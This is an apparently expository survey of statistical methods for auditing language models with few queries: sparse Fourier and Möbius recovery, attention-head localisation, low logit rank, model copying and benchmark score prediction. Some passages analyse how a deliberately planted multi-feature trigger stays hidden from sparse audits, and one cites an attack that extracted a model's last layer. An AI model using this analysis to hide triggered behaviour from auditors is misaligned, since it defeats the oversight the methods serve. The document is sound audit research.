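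The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected evidence on how large t needs to be. In a web server, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused roughly 40% of failures, and a pair of values caused another 30%. A NIST (2016) bulletin reports that no failure found by the institute or other researchers involved more than six parameters. NIST therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six parameters.

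A manageable number of prompts can cover every combination of six feature values. Twenty yes-or-no features give about 2.5 million such combinations, and each prompt covers 38,760 of them. If an auditor sets each feature at random in 1,200 prompts, the chance of covering every combination is about 98%.

Covering a combination once is enough for a program that always fails under the same conditions. If a model fails 5% of the time under some combination, the auditor needs to test that combination about 60 times for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The auditor also has to know which features to vary. A software tester can read the parameters from a specification, but nobody has a complete list of the features that affect a language model. NIST's pattern comes from accidental faults, and someone who deliberately builds a trigger into a model can make the trigger depend on as many features as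 they like.

### A trigger with ten conditions

Suppose a model's failure probability rises by h when d features are all present, and not otherwise. The presence of feature i is m_i, which equals (1 − χ_i)/2, where χ_i is the building block for that feature alone. Multiplying d such factors gives

h · m₁m₂…m_d = (h/2^d) Σ (−1)^|S| χ_S(m),

where S runs over all subsets of the d features and |S| is the number of features in S. The trigger therefore spreads over 2^d Fourier weights, each of size h/2^d.

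With d = 10 and h = 0.5, the trigger has 1,024 weights of about 0.0005 each. Suppose the model's ordinary failure rate is 10% or 50%, depending on an eleventh feature. That feature has a weight of 0.2, about 400 times each of the trigger's weights. If every feature is present in half the prompts, independently of the others, the ordinary variation has a variance of 0.04 and the trigger adds 0.00024. A reconstruction that omits the trigger explains 99.4% of the variance, but it is wrong by 50 percentage points whenever all ten features occur together.

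Keeping more weights improves the reconstruction only slowly. At the trigger, each of the 1,024 terms contributes equally to the jump, so a reconstruction with 200 of them would predict only about 20% of it. SPEX with b = 8 would average four of these weights per bin and could rarely isolate one. The hierarchy that ProxySPEX relies on is present, since every smaller combination has a weight, but the weights are too small to stand out.

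Measuring one of these weights to within its own size takes roughly a million pass-or-fail probes. About 3,000 random prompts have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, which is enough to find it if the triggered behaviour is easy to recognise. Sampling takes much longer when each feature appears in fewer than half of prompts.

The same trigger is sparse in a different basis. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses AND functions as building blocks, so a ten-feature trigger has one weight instead of 1,024. However, some of these functions are too alike for standard compressed sensing to separate. A ten-feature AND is nonzero on only one in 1,024 random masks, and it differs from the AND of nine of those features equally rarely.

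Erginbas and colleagues use group testing instead. They begin with every feature present, which gives the sum of all the weights, and then remove groups of features to see which part of the sum disappears. This takes on the order of s · d · log(n/d) queries for s weights. For one ten-feature trigger among 1,000 features (s = 1, d = 10, n = 1,000), that is about 66 queries, ignoring the constant factor. The method assumes exact readings and weights that never cancel. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier basis for SPEX because the AND basis can amplify small amounts of noise.

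If an auditor already has a prompt that sets off the behaviour, masking parts of it is an efficient way to find out why. But masking only removes words, so it can't reveal a trigger phrase that the original prompt doesn't contain.

### Finding the parts of a model that a task depends on

With white-box access, an auditor can measure the model's components as well as its responses to prompts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the *attention heads* that particular skills depend on. Attention heads are units in each layer of a model that pass information between positions in the text, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them.

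Testing attention heads one at a time takes 1,024 evaluations. A more careful search removes the most important head and then tests all the others again, which takes 5,120 evaluations to find five heads. Bair and colleagues switched off many heads at once, recorded the model's accuracy on 100 questions, and repeated this with about 100 different sets of heads. They chose the sets so that each head was off about equally often, then used a form of ℓ1 minimisation to estimate each head's effect.

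This is much closer than a black-box probe to the mixed measurements in the recovery theorems, because each reading depends on many heads. The number of evaluations is also consistent with the theory. For five heads out of 1,024, k ln(n/k) is 27, and the search uses 100 evaluations, about four times that. Each evaluation requires 100 answers, so the search takes about 10,000 answers in all.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the team switched off the five heads found for each skill. The ranges cover six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

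| Skill | Fall on the skill itself | Fall on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 23–61 | 0.2–1.3 |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 7–49 | 0.7–3.7 |
| Swearing | 22–80 | 0.1–1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17–33 | 0.5–3.6 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the heads found with GSM8K also cut accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, so the heads weren't specific to one set of questions. Two of them accounted for most of the effect on GSM8K. An earlier study had identified the same two with a different method and found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

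The exact list of heads is less reliable. With 100 evaluations, the method found only a third of the top five heads from one-at-a-time testing, and with 300 it found about half. The method also treats the effects of different heads as additive, which ignores interactions between them. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX on the same model and found that these interactions mattered much more in the deeper layers. Even so, on the mathematics task the additive method did about as well with 300 evaluations of the whole model as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations of three layers.

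The results were weakest on the test closest to a safety audit, WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues found no small set of heads whose removal greatly reduced the score. In the two smaller Llama models, switching off a single head reduced the score to chance, but it did the same to the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test in the same format. The head therefore probably helps the model answer multiple-choice questions. An auditor who looked only at the WMDP score might conclude that the hazardous knowledge was gone.

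The heads are also necessary but not sufficient, since the model did poorly when the team kept a skill's heads and switched off most of the others. White-box access therefore lets an auditor find components that a known skill relies on and check the finding by switching them off. It doesn't by itself show which prompts will bring out a behaviour, and the auditor needs a set of questions on which the behaviour appears before starting the search.

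### From one prompt to all prompts

If a function over all prompts has k non-zero weights, it still has at most k when an auditor fixes some of the features and varies the rest. But a function can be sparse around every individual prompt without being sparse over all prompts. For example, the answer to each prompt might depend on exactly one of its words, with no pattern from prompt to prompt in which word it is. An auditor who fully analysed one prompt would then learn nothing about the next.

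SPEX and ProxySPEX compute a new set of weights for every prompt. The seventh word of a film review and the seventh word of a request for medical advice share only their position, so the weights for the two prompts belong to different bases. Analysing 1,000 long prompts with SPEX would take about 38 million calls, and the results would describe only masked versions of those prompts. The attention heads form one basis for the whole model, but Bair and colleagues had to run a separate search for each skill.

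To test premise 2 over many prompts, researchers would have to define features that apply to all of them and vary those features in complete, natural text. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of prompt, which is few enough to measure every kind. With 60 different prompts of each kind, about 61,000 probes would estimate every Fourier weight to within about 0.1 percentage points if the model's failure rate were 5%. An auditor could then count the weights that matter for that model, but only for those ten features.

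## Low-rank structure in a model's output probabilities

Sparse recovery works only if the auditor knows a suitable basis. Even when nobody knows one, a table of the behaviour function's values may have a simple description.

Suppose a table lists how strongly a model leans towards refusing each of 1,000 prompts (the rows) under each of 1,000 system prompts (the columns). If every entry is a danger score for the prompt times a strictness score for the system prompt, all the rows are multiples of a single row. An auditor who measures the first row and the first column, 1,999 entries, can then work out the other 998,001. Each missing entry equals the first entry in its row times the first entry in its column, divided by the entry in the top left corner.

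The *rank* of a table is the smallest number r for which every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows. The table above has rank 1. A rank-r table with n rows and m columns depends on only r(n + m − r) free numbers, so a 1,000-by-1,000 table of rank 3 depends on 5,991 numbers rather than a million.

Low rank is a form of sparsity. Every table is a weighted sum of rank-1 tables, with weights called *singular values*, and the rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Keeping only the terms with the r largest singular values gives the rank-r table with the smallest squared error. One can recover a low-rank table from a few measurements by minimising the sum of its singular values, just as one can recover a sparse list by minimising its ℓ1 norm.

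The rank-1 building blocks come from the table itself, so premise 2's requirement that the auditor know them in advance doesn't apply. Coherence still matters. A table with a single non-zero entry has rank 1, but an auditor who tests one entry at a time can find that entry only by testing it.

### Prompts as rows, continuations as columns

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for low rank in the logits of a single model. They divided each text into a *history*, such as a prompt, and a *future*, a possible continuation. The *extended logit matrix* has a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future f and a next token z. Each entry is the model's logit for z after h followed by f.

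The logits here are *mean-centred*, meaning that each is a token's log probability minus the average log probability over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean-centred logits are 1.39, −0.69 and −0.69. A complete row is enough to generate text from its history, one token at a time.

If the only future is the empty one, the table has low rank by design. A model's last layer computes each logit from a list of internal numbers, and the length of that list (the model's width) limits the rank. The limit might be 4,096 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. *ReFoRM Reading Group* (Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas, 2026), a set of slides for a Stanford seminar, cites an attack that used this fact to extract the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20.

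This limit does not apply to longer futures. Suppose the logits after any text were one fixed list multiplied by a number g that depends on the text. The table of single next tokens would have rank 1. But g could be any function of the text, so a table of g for all combinations of histories and futures could contain any numbers. With 100,000 tokens, and four-token texts split into two-token histories and two-token futures, its rank could reach 10 billion. Low rank in the extended matrix is therefore a property of trained models that researchers have to measure.

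### The measured singular values

Golowich and colleagues took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from separate Wikipedia passages, so most of the combined texts begin on one subject and continue on another. For each future, they kept the 50 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability after that future alone. The resulting table has about 5 billion entries.

The singular values roughly followed a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and about 0.374 for the smaller OLMo-1b before any training. In a table of independent random numbers, by contrast, the singular values are all of similar size.

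The important threshold is α = 1/2. The squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squared singular values beyond the r-th, which fall as i^(−2α). If α is above 1/2, this sum stays finite as the table grows, so a fixed rank gives a fixed relative error at any table size. If α is below 1/2, the sum keeps growing, and a small relative error requires a rank proportional to the size of the table.

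Trained models of different designs were on the same side of the threshold. Mehrotra and colleagues list exponents for four models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters, apparently for squared singular values. Halving these exponents to match the figures above gives a range of 0.56 to 0.57. One of the four models, Mamba, isn't a transformer, the design most language models use. Golowich and colleagues also found similar patterns in scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and general web text.

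Mehrotra and colleagues conclude from exponents like these that a constant number of singular values is enough for a 99% approximation, but that constant can be enormous when α is this close to 1/2. Golowich and colleagues left the largest singular value out of their fit. If the others followed the power law exactly in an unlimited table, capturing 99% of their squared total would take about 10^16 singular values with OLMo-1b's exponent and more than 10^27 with OLMo-7b's.

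For OLMo-7b, the same power law puts about three quarters of that total in the first 500 singular values of a table of the measured size. This is real structure, but keeping only those values leaves a typical error of nearly half the remaining variation.

The extrapolation to larger tables is also uncertain. Golowich and colleagues compared the full table with versions that had 2 to 16 times fewer entries and found almost the same exponent each time, so they expect the law to continue. But they also report that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the table grows, and for OLMo-7b a fall of 0.04 would take it below the threshold.

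### Predicting one prompt from others

If a table has low rank, many of its rows are weighted sums of other rows. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate text from a target prompt by combining the model's outputs on other prompts, a procedure they call LinGen:

1. Choose a large set of helper histories and find weights that make the sum of their rows match the target's row as closely as possible.
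2. Add the text generated so far to each helper history and ask the model for its next-token logits.
3. Add up those logits with the same weights, turn the result into probabilities and draw the next token.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for each further token.

They tested it on OLMo-1b with 50 target prompts from Wikipedia and 40,000 helper histories. In the harder version, they shuffled all the tokens among the helper histories, turning them into nonsense, and did the same to the futures used to find the weights.

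They measured the error by the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in the conference version of *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, give these totals over 15 generated tokens:

| Method | Total KL divergence from OLMo-1b |
|---|---|
| LinGen with nonsense helpers | 4.95 |
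| OLMo-1b at the end of its first training stage | 6.55 |
| LinGen with weights fitted only to the first next token | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b reading only the last five tokens | 17.56 |

LinGen came closer to the finished model than an almost finished version of the same model did. A total of 4.95 means that the two probabilities for each token typically differ by a factor of about 1.4, which compounds to about 140 over 15 tokens. The text was often awkward but on topic. After a prompt about a radio station in Oklahoma, one continuation called the station "a 24/7 transmitter reports that broadcasts to Tulsa".

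Weights fitted only to the first next token did poorly, which shows that longer futures carry information that the last layer's built-in low rank doesn't provide.

LinGen doesn't save probes, though. To find the weights, the team had to query the model on the target prompt itself, followed by each of 10,000 futures. Generating 15 tokens then took 600,000 further queries to the helpers, whereas running the model on the target would have taken 15. The experiment shows that weights fitted on some continuations of a prompt also work on others, but not that an auditor can predict a model's response to a prompt without testing that prompt.

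An auditor could avoid querying the target by taking the weights from a different model. Golowich and colleagues expect this to work because the linear relationships between histories overlapped substantially in every pair of trained models they compared, but they left it to future research. Mehrotra and colleagues list whether weights transfer from open models to the most advanced ones as an unresolved question.

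Other researchers are using linear structure to study training. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) uses it to explain how a dataset can pass on signals that aren't visible in any single example.

### Learning a whole model from queries

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an algorithm can build an accurate copy of a model whose extended logit matrix is close enough to low rank. The algorithm can submit any text to the model and receives the probability of every possible next token.

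Samples of the model's text alone wouldn't be enough in general. Even a rank-2 model can contain a *noisy parity*, a rule in which one token depends, with occasional exceptions, on whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can find such a rule from random examples.

The algorithm stores a small set of representative histories and a small set of test futures for each position in the text. In outline, it works as follows:

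1. **Choose histories.** It generates many histories from the model and keeps a few whose logits on the test futures can be combined to match almost all the others, using only weights of limited size.
2. **Fit new text.** It generates fresh text and finds weights that express each beginning of that text in terms of the stored histories. It solves for the weights at all positions together. Working them out one position at a time could multiply their size, and the errors, at every token.
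3. **Check the fit.** It compares the predicted logits with the model's real logits on fresh continuations.
4. **Learn from failures.** If a prediction is wrong by more than a set threshold, the algorithm adds that continuation to the test futures and starts again.
5. **Stop.** When every check passes, the stored numbers are enough to generate text without any further queries.

The fourth step can't go on for long, because in a table of rank d, each continuation that exposes an error adds a direction that the earlier test futures missed. This can happen only about d times at each position, up to logarithmic factors.

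The theorem bounds the *total variation distance* between the copy and the original, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. If the distance is at most 0.01 and 5% of the original's texts contain some fault, then between 4% and 6% of the copy's texts contain it. A fault that occurs in 0.1% of the original's texts might not occur in the copy's at all.

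The number of queries grows as T¹³d⁴|Σ|⁴/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the text length in tokens, d is the rank, |Σ| is the vocabulary size and ε is the permitted distance. This is polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than the number of possible texts. But for 100 tokens, rank 100, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a distance of 0.1, the formula gives 10^58 queries.

Practical versions may need far fewer. The team ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The rank-4,000 copy produced openings such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

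### The gap between the theorem and real models

The theorem allows the table to be only approximately low rank, as real tables are. For a useful guarantee, the average absolute difference between the model's logits and those of some table of rank d must be below d^(−9.5), even before counting further factors for text length and vocabulary.

Golowich and colleagues measured the error for OLMo2-1b, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures that the model had generated. For ranks d between 5 and 500, the error fell roughly as d^(−0.1). The table compares how the two quantities change relative to their values at rank 1.

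| Rank d | Required, d^(−9.5) | Measured trend, d^(−0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10^−10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 10^−19 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^−29 | 0.50 |

With an exponent of −0.1, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 2^10, or 1,024. Raising the rank from 500 to 512,000 would halve the error, if the trend continued that far. Reducing the error to a tenth would require multiplying the rank by 10 billion.

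Increasing the rank takes a model further from meeting the condition, because the permitted error shrinks much faster than the actual error. Closing the gap would require either a table much closer to low rank than the measurements suggest or a stronger theorem.

Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They argue that their assumption differs from the observed pattern only in the exponent, and that earlier guarantees covered models too simple to produce meaningful language. They don't know whether the permitted error has to shrink with the rank. Mehrotra and colleagues mention parallel work that relaxes the condition, but don't name it.

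### Recovering an attention head

The gap doesn't arise for tables that have low rank by construction, and transformers contain many of these. An attention head uses a d × d table W, where d is now the model's width, to compute how much each position in a text draws on the others. W is the product of two narrower tables, so its rank is at most their smaller dimension, r. Typical values are r = 128 and d = 4,096.

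In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) apply compressed sensing to a model that consists of a single attention head. They first query it with single vectors to learn how it turns vectors into outputs. They then submit pairs of vectors, a + b and b. The first vector's share of the attention is σ(a·Wb), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). They calculate this share from the output and invert σ to get a·Wb exactly.

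Each of these readings is a weighted sum of all the entries of W, like the mixed measurements in the recovery theorems. With random vectors a and b, minimising the sum of singular values recovers W using on the order of rd queries, compared with d² for a method that ignores the low rank. For r = 128 and d = 4,096, that is about 524,000 queries instead of 16.8 million, ignoring constant factors.

Like the method for ridge functions, this one requires submitting arbitrary vectors instead of text, and it needs very precise answers. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a version with d² queries tolerates small errors. But for d = 4,096 and a total error of 0.1 in W, their proof requires the error in each answer to be below one ten-millionth, even in the most favourable case. A pass-or-fail grade on sampled text is far less accurate than that.

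With several heads, queries can't always determine the tables. If two heads use the same W, for example, part of one head's contribution can move to the other without changing any output. This ambiguity wouldn't matter to an auditor, who cares only about the outputs, but it rules out a guarantee of the same kind. How to learn the behaviour of several heads from queries is still an open question.

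### Likely text, full logits and failure rates

The December theorem assumes low rank only on average, over histories and futures that the model would typically write. Suppose one history in a million contains a certain phrase, and the low-rank table gets the logits after that phrase wrong by 10. This raises the average error by only 0.00001. A model could therefore fit the assumption well and still behave quite differently from the table's predictions on an unusual prompt.

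Golowich and colleagues designed their algorithm to query only texts made by joining pieces that the model generated, with an arbitrary token at the join, because the low-rank pattern might not hold for other texts. An auditor looking for dangerous behaviour often wants to test those other texts.

The experiments with nonsense prompts are some evidence that the structure extends beyond likely text. Shuffled Wikipedia tokens are very improbable, yet the relationships between histories largely carried over to them. But shuffled text differs from a prompt written to make a model misbehave, and we can't infer much about any one shuffled text from an average over thousands.

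Access is another obstacle, because many commercial interfaces return sampled text without the full set of logits. An auditor can estimate logits by sampling the next token repeatedly, but has to wait for even the least likely tokens to appear. Golowich and colleagues give a bound of the order of e^(2λ)|Σ|/ε² samples per text, where λ is the size of the largest logit, |Σ| the vocabulary size and ε the permitted error. For λ = 10, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 5 × 10^15 samples per text.

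Some interfaces let the user raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. Raising it enough to divide all the logits by 10 would reduce the required number of samples to about 7 billion. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether any efficient algorithm can work from ordinary samples alone. An auditor who works inside the developer or tests a model with downloadable weights can read the logits directly.

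An auditor usually wants to know the probability of a harmful answer. Calculating it requires converting logits into probabilities and adding them up over all the harmful answers the model might write, and neither step preserves low rank. Golowich and colleagues point out that tables of probabilities are not close to low rank, because different histories lead to almost entirely different continuations.

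Some simpler measures do keep the low-rank structure. If an auditor ends every prompt with the same yes-or-no question, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" is the difference between two columns of the matrix. With several such questions, the table of these differences can't have a higher rank than the matrix. The table would show how the model answers questions about its conduct, which may differ from what it does when a user asks for help. Neither the logit measurements nor the evidence of low rank in tables of benchmark scores for many models shows whether a table of graded failure rates has low rank.

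## Predicting untested benchmark scores from a few tested ones

When a company releases a new model, dozens of earlier models already have scores on many of the same benchmarks. These scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty, because nobody runs every benchmark on every model. If the table has low rank, an auditor could run a few benchmarks on the new model and calculate its scores on the rest. This should be easier than predicting the model's answer to a single prompt, because each score averages over many prompts.

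### Filling in the table

*Matrix completion* fills in the missing cells of a low-rank table from the known ones. Suppose model A scores 50% in maths and 80% in coding, and model B has been tested only in maths, where it scores 80%. B's odds of a correct answer in maths are 4 to 1, four times A's. If the same ratio holds in coding, B's odds there are 16 to 1, or a score of 94%. Working with odds helps because adding B's 30-point lead in maths to A's coding score would give an impossible 110%.

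Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, apply this idea to public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, works as follows:

1. It converts each percentage score s to log-odds, log(s/(100 − s)), and rescales every benchmark to have the same average and spread.
2. It takes the average of a model's known scores as a starting guess for the missing ones.
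3. It adds a rank-2 correction, in which each model has two numbers and each benchmark has two weights. It fits these to the known scores by least squares, with a penalty on large values, alternating between the models' numbers and the benchmarks' weights.
4. It converts the results back to percentages.

A rank-2 table of this size depends on only 430 numbers, so 2,604 scores could be enough to determine it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give evidence that the table is approximately rank 2. In the largest blocks with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. This test is fairly easy to pass because the blocks are small. One has 42 models but only four benchmarks, so four factors would explain all of its variation.

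The evidence from hidden scores is stronger. When the team hid some scores and predicted them with tables of different rank, the error was lowest at rank 2. With scores in log-odds, rank 2 was still best when they removed the 17 newest models and predicted each of them from older ones. But the best rank for prediction also depends on how much data there is, so a third factor could be real but too weak to estimate from a table that is three quarters empty.

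One of the two factors is general capability, which raises scores on almost every benchmark. The other separates long-context and coding tests from competition maths and tests in which an agent searches for information. Earlier studies that Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite found similarly few factors. One found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks, and another found three factors for 29 models on 27 tasks.

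### How close the predictions come

The table shows BenchPress's median error in several tests. For comparison, guessing each benchmark's average gives a median error of about 10 points.

| Known scores for the model | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| A random half of its published scores | 4.6 |
| Five benchmarks chosen to minimise the error | 3.93 |
| Five benchmarks chosen from a list of cheap ones | 4.55 |
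| New model, one random score | 9.20 |
| New model, five random scores | 4.83 |
| New model, ten random scores | 2.57 |

The five chosen benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected them on the same table they used to measure the error, so they warn against expecting the same 3.93 error elsewhere. They also counted the known scores on these five benchmarks as predictions with zero error. Those make up at most 420 of the 2,604 scores, so 3.93 lies between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict.

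Counting the errors on known scores as zero matters more for new models. The team took 27 models and predicted each one's scores using only models released before it. Grok 3 Beta had 21 published scores. Once ten of them are known, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the other eleven. Its reported error is 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 scores, so ten known ones have little direct effect on the median, and its error is 5.7 points. The drop from 4.83 to 2.57 in the table is therefore partly due to how the team calculated the error.

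BenchPress is better at comparing models than its errors might suggest. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, it ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. It also worked on other data, with a median error of 4.43 points on an updated table from August 2026 (129 models and 253 benchmarks) and 2.87 points on scores from HELM, an older public collection. On HELM, however, guessing each benchmark's median score already gave a median error of 4.12 points.

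A median gives little information about large errors. BenchPress's prediction intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. Predictions with that much uncertainty can't replace a test whose result decides whether a company releases a model.

### When the predictions fail

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested which conditions make a prediction unreliable. Errors were larger on benchmarks where models' scores vary widely, and for models with low scores. They also grew when the team removed any of the following from the table:

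- most of the known scores for the benchmark or the model
- other benchmarks that correlated strongly with the target benchmark
- other models with a similar pattern of scores
- recently released models, when the target was new

The team used signs like these, along with disagreement between different prediction methods, to estimate the risk of error for each cell. The 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk had a median error of 1.83 points. An auditor could accept those and run the actual benchmark for the rest. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model unlike any in the table.

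### Gaps that are not random

The standard guarantees for matrix completion don't cover this table. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) notes that classical results assume the known cells are a uniform random sample. It also describes a standard condition called *incoherence*, which requires that no single row or column dominate a factor. A failure that occurs in only one model on one benchmark violates this condition.

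Public scores are far from a random sample. Popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, and developers often report newer models on different tests from older ones. In the extreme case, old models would have scores only on old benchmarks and new models only on new benchmarks. Suppose every score is the model's strength times the benchmark's weight. Doubling the strength of every new model and halving the weight of every new benchmark leaves all the known scores unchanged, but it doubles the predictions for new models on old benchmarks and halves those for old models on new benchmarks. Collecting more scores of the same kind wouldn't help us tell which predictions are right.

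Some benchmarks in the real table include both old and new models, so the split is less clean. But developers can also leave out tests on which their model did badly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid and predicted only scores that someone had chosen to publish, so the errors on unpublished scores could be larger. They also point out that prompts, settings and grading differ between sources, and that BenchPress predicts the score implied by published results, which may differ from the result of a controlled test.

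One correction for uneven data is to give more weight to observations that were unlikely to be made. Li and colleagues do this for a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers and popular models receive many more votes. An observation with a one-in-ten chance of appearing counts ten times as much as one certain to appear. The method requires a good estimate of those chances, and it can't help with scores that had no chance of being observed. An auditor who runs the tests can avoid the problem by choosing at random which benchmarks to run on which models.

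### Placing probes with a learned basis

Compressed sensing usually relies on random measurements because the experimenter doesn't know which building blocks a signal contains. Past data can sometimes provide that information. Manohar, Brunton and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Sparse Sensor Placement for Reconstruction*, use past examples both to build the basis and to decide where to measure:

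1. Put the past examples side by side in a table and calculate its singular value decomposition, which gives a ranked list of patterns. Keep the r strongest.
2. Place a sensor where these patterns have the largest combined size.
3. At every other location, subtract the part that the first sensor already reveals. Place the next sensor where the most remains, and repeat.
4. In a new case, take readings at the chosen locations, find the weights of the r patterns by least squares, and add up the weighted patterns to get the full signal.

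The third step, *QR pivoting*, keeps the sensors from duplicating each other. Suppose past scores show two patterns, general strength and coding skill, which affect three tests by different amounts.

| Test | General strength | Coding skill | Combined size | Left after choosing test A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | – |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

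The method picks test A and then test C. Test B has a larger combined size than C, but it measures almost the same thing as A.

Manohar and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, with about 90,000 grid points. They learned 42 patterns from the first 100 snapshots and reconstructed the remaining 51. With only 42 sensors, the reconstruction was nearly as accurate as the best possible combination of the 42 patterns, and orders of magnitude more accurate than with random sensors. By comparison, for a signal with 42 non-zero weights in a generic basis of that size, the compressed sensing formula k ln(n/k) gives about 320 measurements, before the constant factor.

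The test cases in this experiment closely resembled the past data because they were later moments of the same repeating flow. A new signal may contain something that the old patterns can't describe. The reconstruction then either omits it or wrongly represents it as a mixture of familiar patterns. With exactly as many sensors as patterns, the fit normally matches every reading perfectly, so the readings don't reveal the error. Manohar and colleagues recommend their method when there is enough training data, and compressed sensing when the structure of the signal is unknown.

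The choice of locations is also a weakness for an audit. If the patterns describe how past cases differed from their average, a location where all past cases agreed has a value of zero in every pattern, so the method would not put a sensor there. In a table of models and prompts, those locations include every prompt that all earlier models refused. The method would therefore miss a new model complying with one of those prompts, which is the behavior the auditor most wants to know about.

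The choice of BenchPress's five benchmarks is another example of placement based on past data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked them one at a time, each time adding the benchmark that reduced the error most. To check this shortcut, they tried all 142,506 sets of five from the 30 most promising benchmarks, and the same five came out best. Randomly chosen benchmarks did clearly worse. They recommend repeating the selection whenever the table changes.

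### Fifty items from one benchmark

The same approach can shorten a single benchmark. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method used the full results of a set of earlier models, plus a new model's results on at most 50 items, to estimate the new model's score on the whole benchmark.

The simplest method is to test 50 random items and take the average. Another is to fit a regression on earlier models that predicts the full score from those 50 items. The team also tried 10,000 random sets of items and kept the one whose regression did best. GP-IRT, a more elaborate method from earlier work, selects representative items and estimates each item's difficulty and each model's ability.

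The table shows the average error in percentage points. For the "similar" column, the team split the models at random into earlier and new ones. For the "stronger" column, the earlier models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30%.

| Method (50 items) | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
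| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Weighted estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Among similar models, regression on random items reduced the error by 37% on average across the benchmarks. Searching through 10,000 sets of items raised this only to 42%, so most of the gain came from the regression. By contrast, the choice of benchmarks mattered a lot in BenchPress, probably because five random benchmarks can easily miss a whole area of ability, while 50 random items from one benchmark represent it fairly well.

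For stronger models, the regression's error was about three times that of a plain average. The regression was fitted only to weak models, and its predictions tend towards their scores. Adding items doesn't fix this, as even with 200 items the regression was off by 11.1 points and the plain average by 2.0. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average for stronger models, which are the ones companies most need to test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress isn't meant to predict a model's scores from those of weaker models alone.

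How much a new model differs from the earlier ones therefore matters, as well as how much the untested prompts differ from the tested ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how much more often a new model was right and wrong on the same items as the earlier models than their scores alone would imply. For almost every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger when this similarity was low.

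### A correction that can't do much harm

The weighted estimator in the table, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from statistics, starts from the plain average and corrects it for an unusually easy or hard sample. It fits a regression that predicts the new model's result on each item from the earlier models' results on that item. If the benchmark has N items and the auditor tests n of them, the estimate is

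(average on tested items) + (N − n)/N × (predicted average on untested items − predicted average on tested items).

Suppose a model is tested on 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items and gets 74% of them right. The regression predicts 70% on those 50 items and 60% on the other 950, which suggests that the sample was easy. The estimated score on all 1,000 items subtracts this 10-point gap, weighted by the untested share of the items, which gives 74 − 0.95 × 10, or 64.5%.

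If the predictions are worthless, the two predicted averages tend to be about equal, and the estimate stays close to the plain average. Unlike the regression, the method therefore doesn't tend to underestimate strong models. Its benefit depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and actual results on individual items. For a large benchmark, it removes up to ρ² of the variance, so a correlation of 0.5 would remove up to 25% and reduce the typical error by up to 13%.

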